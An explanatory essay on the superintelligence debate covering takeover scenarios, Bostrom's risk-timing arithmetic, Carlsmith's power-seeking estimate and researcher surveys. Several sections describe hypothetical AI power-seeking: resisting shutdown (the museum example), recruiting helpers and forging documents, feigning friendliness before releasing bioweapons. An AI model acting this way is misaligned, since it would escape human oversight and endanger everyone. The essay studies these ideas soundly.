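Newport published this on 10 September 2026, and later results count against him. METR's November study of Anthropic covered technical details, although the public can't see all of them. The proofs of October and November also show that language models can produce ideas that specialists had sought for decades. If superintelligence needs many more innovations, systems that can find such proofs might supply some of them.

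He could still be right that AI lacks something essential. In the tests, AI did worst at designing a useful evaluation and judging a philosophical argument. Both require a sense of what is worth doing, which may matter more in research than the ability to solve a problem someone else has set. But this is now a claim about how quickly models will improve at judgement, and it no longer justifies the title's confidence in calling superintelligence a fairy tale.

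### A lead that no rival could close

Even an intelligence explosion might leave several developers close together. Naam estimates that real task lengths at OpenAI and Google differed by only about three minutes in September. Engineers also carry knowledge between companies, as Jacob Coxon did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Outsiders could still miss a gap, because the companies keep models stronger than those they release and run them with far more computing power than customers can buy.

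Whether a small lead grows depends on λ − β, the same exponent that governs the explosion. Suppose two companies follow identical paths, one of them three months behind. If λ − β is 0.5, the leader's AI is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's after one year, 2.6 times after three years and six times after 39 months. If λ − β is zero, the ratio stays at 1.2. If it is −0.5, the follower slowly catches up. Nobody yet knows the true value, so a three-month lead could prove decisive or trivial.

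Bostrom, who introduced the term "singleton" in a 2005 article, left open whether one would form but said he believed it would. The Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* rejects this view and divides the case for it into two assumptions. The first is that recursive self-improvement will happen, and the second is that better technology tends to centralise power, because the strong can use what they have to dominate the weak. History gives the second assumption some support, since a single government can now rule a billion people, which no Bronze Age king could do. Several AIs might also form a singleton by merging, if they could make agreements that none of them could break.

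Palladium objects that no mind or government stays united. A ruling AI would need specialised parts, such as one to run its factories and another its defences, and each part would seek more resources. With no outside enemy to force them to cooperate, the parts would become rivals. The AI's values would change too, because it had formed them for a world that its success would transform. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spent years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its goals and cooperate with its own copies. They failed, and Palladium connects this with theorems by Gödel and others about what a formal system can prove about itself.

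Signal delay gives the objection some extra support. A signal takes about 0.02 seconds to cross the United States by cable. That would feel like more than five hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, like the one Harris imagined. If such a mind were split between the two coasts, its halves would have plenty of time to reach different conclusions.

The theorems prove less than Palladium suggests. They limit what a system can prove, but people often cooperate without proof. Copies of one AI could also start with identical goals, unlike a king's ministers. The essay's best argument is the historical one about factions, but it shows only that a singleton would eventually break up. The Roman Empire ruled the Mediterranean for centuries before it broke up. A civil war between the parts of an AI also wouldn't put people back in charge.

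### From a lead to control

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not conquer the world, partly because it had few bombs and partly because its leaders and voters didn't want another war. The chance ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. So a lead that looks decisive may not last long enough, or the people who have it may not use it.

An AI with a large lead in ability would also face physical limits. It could design a better drone quickly, but somebody would still have to mine the copper, build the motors and deploy the drones. Its data centres would be in fixed locations, where a government could cut off the power or send in the army. States with nuclear submarines could threaten retaliation however capable the AI was. To take control against resistance, the AI would need either many machines that obeyed it or many human helpers.

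An AI seeking power may find human helpers more easily than one might expect. Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec Empire within about two years. Better weapons and smallpox helped him, but so did tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. An AI that could pay well, forge documents and give good military advice might recruit allies in the same way. Politics would then help the AI gain power instead of limiting it, because a divided world always contains people who would accept a powerful ally. How likely an AI would be to attempt this depends on its aims.

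Control is the part of the argument with the least evidence. No benchmark measures the ability to take over a country, and the historical cases support both sides. The physical limits would matter most if a system that had just pulled ahead tried to seize power suddenly. They would matter much less if people had already automated their armies, factories and power stations, because the AI would have the machines it needed from the start.

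### How much power a ruler needs

Intelligence has limits that no amount of self-improvement removes. A superintelligence could not beat a competent ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the game always ends in a draw when both sides play well. It could not forecast the weather in London on a given afternoon next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. It could not read a letter that had been burned and scattered, send a message faster than light, or write a program that correctly decides, for any other program, whether it will ever stop.

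These limits would not prevent an AI from ruling, because its human opponents would have them too. A ruler only needs to be able to defeat any group that tries to remove it, and controlling payments, communications, electricity and most of the weapons might be enough for that. Human dictators have ruled with less, and few of them were the cleverest people in their countries. An AI no more capable than a good general or a good banker might rule if it could run a million copies of itself and people had already put it in charge of those systems.

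An AI ruler could make enormous mistakes and stay in power. In 1941 Stalin ignored repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, and millions of people died as a result, but he ruled until his death in 1953. An AI whose soldiers and police were machines would be even harder to remove.

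## What could be gained by building superintelligence?

Superintelligence could bring cures for most diseases, much faster growth in poor countries and better defences against pandemics. The case for it is strongest in medicine, where a shortage of good ideas holds back progress, and weakest in politics, where the obstacle is usually that people want different things. If the benefits are as large as its supporters hope, and nothing safer could provide them, people alive today might gain from building it even at a high risk of disaster, though this leaves out future generations.

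### Medicine, poverty and science

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives one of the fullest accounts of the benefits. It describes what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do in its first five to ten years. In biology, Amodei expects these AIs to make as much progress in that time as human scientists would make in 50 to 100 years.

This estimate rests on Amodei's view that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. If the delay was due to a missing idea, millions of capable AI researchers might have found it quickly. Amodei guesses that they could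 make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

He predicts the following, while warning that the details will almost certainly be wrong:

- Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- Cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more.
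- Medicine could prevent Alzheimer's disease and cure most mental illness.
- People could live to about 150.

The last prediction, a doubling of the human lifespan, is the shakiest. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he admits that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. The second would require slowing ageing, which no treatment has yet done in people.

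Amodei is less confident about poverty. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person, about $13,000, in five to ten years. It would take at least ten, because 20% annual growth from his starting figure of $2,000 per person gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The most successful East Asian economies of the late twentieth century grew by about 10% a year.

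Almost nothing on this list requires an AI ruler. A malaria vaccine works just as well if the AI that designed it has no power over anyone. Economic policy is a less clear case. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers", but he also writes that governments should not turn over their economic policy to an AI.

### What AI has delivered so far

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on a placebo. But its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and their head of research rejects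 the description "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, fits the label better, because generative AI chose both the protein to target and the molecule to target it with. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, and its main results are expected in October 2029.

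*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, but that this advantage may not last. Even a lasting advantage in the first phase would only slightly increase the number of drugs that pass all three. According to FDA figures, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so about six in every hundred pass all three. If AI raised the first figure to 90% and did not change the others, about eight would pass. Larger gains would have to come from finding drugs that work better, which the later phases test.

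This record doesn't refute Amodei's prediction, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, and the drugs now in trials came from much weaker systems. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a very effective drug could have a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. Still, unlike AI's recent proofs in mathematics, new drugs have to be tested in patients. Rentosertib's final trial will take about three years, and a drug against ageing might need longer.

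### Protection from pandemics, war and other dangers

Supporters also hope that superintelligence would protect humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that it could counter new bioweapons, help countries avoid war and advise on the likely results of major decisions. He thinks the danger from technologies other than AI will probably grow, so a world without superintelligence would not be safe either.

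Pandemics are the most convincing example. If a new virus appeared, a superintelligence might design a vaccine within hours, predict where the virus would spread and plan how to make billions of doses. People would still have to build the factories and agree to the injections. The same ability could help someone design the virus. Bostrom himself thinks AI just short of AGI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable huge swarms of armed drones or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Superintelligence would then be protecting people partly from dangers AI had created. Bostrom sees these dangers as a reason to move quickly through the period when AI is just short of AGI, but they are also a reason to avoid entering that period.

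War is a harder problem than disease because an enemy can buy AI too. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will naturally advance peace or democracy in the way he expects it to advance health, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. An AI that only gave advice could not stop a government determined to fight, but one that could disarm every government might. Giving an AI final authority would therefore help more with preventing war than with achieving any of the other benefits.

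### Whether more intelligence would solve the problem

The philosophical draft *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues that superintelligence might be unable to do what its supporters promise. It also argues that intelligence is not a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their lives, and a bat with a chimpanzee's abilities would not necessarily be better at being a bat. So calling a system superintelligent doesn't establish that it would be good at ending poverty. A system with every possible ability might solve any problem that has a solution, but it could need so much computing time that it solved climate change too late. A more limited system would be faster but might lack an ability it needed.

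This is a good objection to people who treat intelligence as magic, but supporters don't need a machine with every possible ability. A system much better than the best chemists and engineers might invent a very cheap battery, even if it were weak in other areas.

The draft's point about cooperation is stronger. Problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. There may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time. New technology can sometimes make cooperation unnecessary. If clean power costs less than coal, people will buy it without a treaty. But new technology doesn't remove the conflict of interest when two countries claim the same land or a corrupt minister profits from bribes.

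The draft also objects to harming the climate by expanding data centres now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage later. It suggests that the attempt could even cause human extinction through climate change, but it doesn't estimate how much warming AI would add. More troubling, it claims that a system able to find solutions people have missed would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might choose goals that are bad for people. If so, the benefits and the danger would both come from the system's ability to set its own goals.

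### The argument from existing lives

Bostrom's main argument concerns people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die too. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. A patient may sensibly choose an operation that could kill them at once because the disease will otherwise kill them soon.

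The calculation is simple. Suppose people have *L*₀ years left on average without superintelligence and *L*₁ years with it, and that building it has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately. If nobody builds it, people get *L*₀ years. If someone does, they get (1 − *p*)*L*₁ years on average. Building gives more years when

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40, roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth (73) and its median age (a little over 30). For *L*₁, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With these values, building superintelligence gives people more years of life on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 97%.

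| Average years left with superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking, if people otherwise have 40 years |
|---|---|
| 60 (Bostrom's cautious case) | 33% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 117 (a 33-year-old who lives to 150, as Amodei hopes) | 66% |
| 1,400 (Bostrom's main case) | 97% |

The figure of 40 is probably a little low, because people who have survived to 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 years would still give 96%. The figure of 1,400 matters much more. Reaching it would require medicine to stop ageing altogether, and curing every major disease would not be enough.

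The highest acceptable risk also differs from person to person. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, it would be 71% for someone with 8 years left and 22% for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour building it sooner.

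The formula includes only two outcomes, a good long life or immediate death, and leaves out survivors who wish they were dead. If a 1,400-year life could be as bad as the good one is good, anyone who thought the two equally likely would expect to gain nothing by building superintelligence. The formula also leaves out who is in charge, so an AI ruler that kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years but never let them make another important decision would count as a complete success.

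### Gambling with everyone's life

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. He allows for this by counting each extra year as worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. This adjustment lowers the acceptable risk in the simple formula only from 97% to 93%.

Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people value each year 3% less than the year before it, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The acceptable risk then falls to 44%. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year merely because it is later, but economists often make this assumption, and Bostrom uses the 3% rate in most of his later calculations. (He also tries making life after superintelligence twice as good, which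 raises the figure to 72%.)

Spreading the risk differently exposes a deeper problem. Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when the system starts. A plan might be certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and let the other three live for 1,400 years. The survivors would live a total of 4,200 years, compared with 4,000 for all 100 people without the plan, so the plan scores better under the formula. Almost everyone would call the plan monstrous. The total number of years therefore can't be all that matters.

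Consent matters too. A heart patient who chooses an operation accepts the risk only for themselves. A company that launched a superintelligence would be taking the risk for more than eight billion people without having asked most of them.

### Whether to wait

The choice between building now and never building is too narrow, because people might build later, when they know how to do it more safely. Bostrom calculates how long existing people should wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk now and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. The best delay is then

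*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays, before any allowance for impatience or dislike of gambling. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its own formula gives about 31, which appears here instead.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
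|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits are justified when research makes AI safer at a moderate pace. If research makes AI safer very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting mostly means that more people die before the cures arrive.

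These numbers overstate the harm of waiting, however, even if only existing people matter. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people are much more likely to die decades from now than soon, so a constant rate of 2.5% counts many deaths too early. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years instead of eight months. That is slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

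Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it fully, because researchers could learn much more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months of the pause. He calculates that if the risk starts at 20%, existing people should wait those 16 months and then launch, with the risk still at about 10%.

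The speed of this progress is an assumption, and nobody can measure it before the system exists. The plan also needs a developer with enough of a lead to stop, and Bostrom says any company's lead is only a few months. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### If future generations count

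Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He doesn't claim that this approach is complete, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity more likely to survive.

If all that matters is whether humanity has a long future, waiting another year to build superintelligence is worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers add in that year. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any year. The best delay is then 29 years, by which time the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If the yearly chance from other dangers is 1% instead, the best delay is eight years and the remaining risk from AI is almost 9%. The case for superintelligence as protection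 therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without it, which nobody knows well.

Considering future generations weakens the case for building superintelligence soon more than the case for ever building it. They would also benefit from the cures it produced. If those cures arrived in 2060 instead of 2030, the people who died in between would lose out, but a child born in 2100 would not.

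Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments about AI on a popular podcast and found that guests who disagreed about the danger to humanity differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Values matter more in deciding when to launch a superintelligence. Two people who agree on every forecast could still choose differently, one launching within months and the other waiting a generation.

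### If narrower AI could do most of the work

The heart patient would have less reason to risk the operation if a pill worked almost as well. Similarly, if narrower AI could extend people's lives, *L*₀ in the formula should be the years they would have with its help. Suppose superintelligence would give people 80 years. The highest acceptable risk is 50% if they would otherwise have 40 years, 25% if narrower AI could give them 60, and 2.5% if it could give them 78.

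This objection is much weaker if only superintelligence could stop ageing. If people could expect 60 more years of life with narrower AI and 1,400 with superintelligence, the acceptable risk would still be 96%. Bostrom does consider medical progress without AGI. He writes that if deaths from ageing looked set to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now. But he treats such progress as a variation on his main model, and thinks it is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

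Some evidence suggests that narrow tools can achieve a lot. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, though it can't do unrelated tasks such as military planning or banking. Amodei replies that tools for analysing data are not enough. He thinks biology will speed up greatly only with an AI that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and directing experiments.

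Even an AI that could do everything a biologist does would not need to be good at military strategy or political persuasion, although it may be hard to build one without those abilities. If developers can, an advantage of trying narrower AI first is that people could still build superintelligence later if the narrower AI disappointed them, whereas they might be unable to try the alternative after a superintelligence failed.

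## Could building it destroy humanity?

Building superintelligence could destroy humanity, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers has aims that are good for them. Serious people put the chance of this anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%, and the evidence from real AI systems is too mixed to settle the question.

Critics sometimes call building an all-powerful AI self-harm by the human species. People have wiped out many other species, but no animal has ever deliberately built a more capable rival to itself. Self-harm doesn't require a wish to suffer, since smokers harm themselves without wanting cancer. But the phrase is unfair to most people, who have had no say in what a few companies are building.

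### How a machine could end up with the wrong aims

Intelligence does not guarantee good aims. If a programmer changes a strong chess program so that it tries to get itself checkmated, it will use all its skill to force a reluctant opponent to win. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim. Some philosophers reply that a clever enough mind would discover what is right and then do it. But a mind can discover what is right without caring about it, and plenty of intelligent people have understood how much suffering they were causing and carried on.

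Survival and resources are useful for most aims, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Suppose a museum gives a very capable AI one aim, to stop its paintings from fading. The AI can't protect the paintings if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More money would buy better climate control, and control of the local power station would prevent blackouts. Visitors bring in light and damp, so the paintings would be safer without them. Nobody gave the AI a wish to survive or gain power, but both would help it do its job. Other aims might outweigh this reason to seek power. An AI that had to protect the paintings only until Friday, or that cared more about obeying the curator, would have much less reason to take over a power station.

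The museum chose its AI's aim, but developers of modern AI can't do that directly. They adjust billions of numbers in a model until it behaves well in training, and several different aims may produce the same good behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a simple video game. They rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, because both aims led to the same behaviour in training.

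A mistake like this is harmless in a game, but a system that combined a slightly wrong aim with great ability and a reason to stop people from correcting it might do enormous damage. This doesn't show that disaster is likely. Training might produce aims that are close enough to the right ones, and much of the argument is about how close they would have to be.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

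Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think disaster is close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They can see every number inside a model but can't read off from those numbers what it will try to do.
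2. Training for difficult tasks produces systems that behave as if they want things, because a system that keeps working around obstacles succeeds more often than one that gives up.
3. What they want will not be what their makers intended. Natural selection favoured early humans who ate energy-rich food, and so gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An observer of our ancestors could hardly have predicted sucralose, and an AI's favourite things might be just as hard to predict from its training.
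4. Very few strange aims are best served by keeping people alive and free. People use land and energy, and they might build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. The AI could therefore have reasons to get rid of them without hating them.
5. The AI would win. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict the result. The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer, recruits human helpers and releases a disease.
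6. Humanity gets only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't learn from this one if it kills them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs.

They conclude that the world should stop building such systems under an international treaty. *The Problem* (2025), a separate introduction they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, makes a similar case and adds evidence that AI won't stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI advanced in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

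This argument relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection, and the comparison is weaker than it looks. Natural selection involved no planning or explanation, whereas developers can test a model, correct it and retrain it. They also start with a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. And natural selection partly succeeded, since most parents love their children, which is quite close to what it favoured.

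Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that quite close isn't enough. For example, an AI that cared about people's reported happiness would behave well while the easiest way to raise the reports was to make people happy. It might behave differently once it was powerful enough to control the reports. This is a reasonable worry, but it better supports the claim that things could easily go wrong than the claim that everyone would die.

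Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test the theory. Their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but their point is fair. If bad behaviour by a model is taken as evidence that AI is dangerous, and good behaviour as evidence that AI is hiding the danger, then no behaviour could count as evidence of safety. Nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction either, because nobody would survive it. But researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to extinction, especially whether the aims a model learns in training hold up in new situations.

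### Pinker against Alexander

The most widely read exchange on the subject in 2026 began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, invited the psychologist Steven Pinker to defend his scepticism in a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates reward clever remarks over truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", such as the one in which an AI turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. Alexander answered on 6 October, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November.

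Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), replies that his argument doesn't depend on such a sweeping view of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human intelligence.

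Alexander also points to Pinker's record. In 2022 the two discussed why models couldn't add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do such sums, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Abilities also tend to rise together. The models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds.

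Alexander has the stronger argument here. Pinker is right that abilities are uneven, as METR found when models that excelled at programming failed to design a useful test. But a machine can be dangerous without being good at everything, and needing to run experiments would slow it down without making it safe.

Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* contains two arguments that bear more directly on extinction. He agrees that intelligence and motives are separate, and he finds this reassuring. He argues that humans evolved to compete for dominance, and that a machine without this history would have no reason to want to dominate anyone. The museum example suggests a problem with this argument, because the AI had no wish to dominate anyone but still had a use for the power station.

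He also thinks the feared AI is a contradiction, because it is supposed to be brilliant enough to outwit everybody yet stupid enough to misunderstand a simple order. This objection works well against the crudest version of the paperclip story, but less well against a system that understands its order perfectly and has some other aim. A tax adviser, for example, may know exactly what a law was for and still help clients get around it.

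Electricity is a harder question for Alexander. In Robbins's (2026) satirical summary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker treats the AI's need for human-made chips and power as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working, but it could avoid this by waiting until it no longer needed people. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes such a scenario from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. The AI appears friendly, cures most diseases and covers the prairies with factories and solar panels before releasing biological weapons in 2030. Pinker finds this ridiculous. The details are arbitrary, but the scenario shows why an AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts.

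The two disagree less about policy than their tone suggests, since Robbins finds that both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

### Disagreements about speed and second chances

Other sceptics doubt the timing more than the possibility. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks AI is already doing harm and that talk of extinction by 2030 has made that harm harder to deal with. He defends Jacob Coxon against false stories about his career but argues that some of what Coxon said was outside his expertise. It is much easier to show that people will survive until 2030 than that they would survive a superintelligence built in 2040.

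Koçak and colleagues compared the reasoning of two podcast guests. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects defences to develop as new dangers appear. In his view, if someone's AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it, as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for any system to get far ahead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because the most complicated software ever written would have to contain no errors for a hundred years or more while it kept changing itself.

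Yampolskiy probably asks for too much, because engineers make aeroplanes safe without removing every error. But aeroplane makers learned a lot from crashes, and he thinks developers of a superintelligence would have no chance to learn from failures in this way. LeCun's defence works only if the assistants are trustworthy and nearly as capable as the attacker.

The two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable and on what AI could do when they spoke, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. This is typical of the debate. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other outright, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. Evidence could in principle settle much of this disagreement, though it might come too late.

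### How to calculate a chance of disaster

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, made one of the most careful estimates of this risk. He broke the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
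| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive anyway | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
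| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future | 95% | 5.1% |

The result depends heavily on the inputs, and modest changes to them can move it a long way.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original numbers | 5% |
| The first two steps are certain | 10% |
| They are certain, and the chance that safe AI is much harder to build is 80% | 20% |
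| They are certain, and the chance that safe AI is much harder to build is 10% | 2.5% |
| Every step has a 95% chance | 74% |
| Every step has a 30% chance | 0.07% |

Someone who finds each step very likely therefore reaches an estimate about a thousand times higher than someone who finds each step rather unlikely. The estimate also depends on how the problem is divided up. Carlsmith's list makes disaster look unlikely because many things must go wrong for it to happen. Listing what must go right for humanity to survive has the opposite effect. Suppose survival requires that researchers solve alignment, that every developer uses the solution and that nobody deliberately removes it. If each of these has a 70% chance, humanity survives only 34% of the time.

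In the last step of his argument, Carlsmith treats the permanent loss of human power as almost certainly a catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies. Someone who would welcome rule by a kind AI might give this a much lower probability, although an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes is unlikely to be kind.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The first two steps now look close to certain, since companies have AI that plans and carries out long tasks and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build more. That change alone doubles his original estimate. There is some evidence about how hard it is to build safe AI, but nothing has tested whether an AI could permanently take power from everyone.

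Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such figures, known in the industry as "p(doom)", sound scientific but have no data behind them. Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. It is true that we have no record of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate the odds of survival. The figures are also easy to misstate. For example, Shendruk quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade", then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

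Even one person's estimates can differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton has accepted 10% as reasonable, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote him as saying he thinks the risk is above 50%. According to Pinker, Alexander's estimates range from one in five to one in three.

An estimate can still be useful for showing how worried someone is. A person who puts the risk at 10% should support precautions that would make no sense at one in a million, and Carlsmith's method at least shows which belief is behind the worry. But these estimates are too imprecise for the second digit to mean anything.

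### What surveys of AI researchers found

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The 2024 results are the latest for which the wording is clear. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the group surveyed 1,580 researchers that year who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% risk that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

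That wording combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A researcher who expected a machine to rule forever over healthy, comfortable people could answer yes without expecting anyone to die. So the result shows wide concern about permanently losing control, but not how many researchers expect extinction.

Reports of the 2023 survey often lost this distinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the resulting headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% was the median answer to a question about extinction or disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcomes caused specifically by a human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. That makes little sense, since an outcome can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from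 any cause at all, so the researchers evidently didn't have precise probabilities in mind.

Survey results can also be skewed if worried people are more likely to reply. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. A deeper limitation is that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of civilisation. Respondents' forecasts about AI itself have also changed quickly. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had estimated. The 2024 answers also came before AI's major advances in mathematics. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible but a guess.

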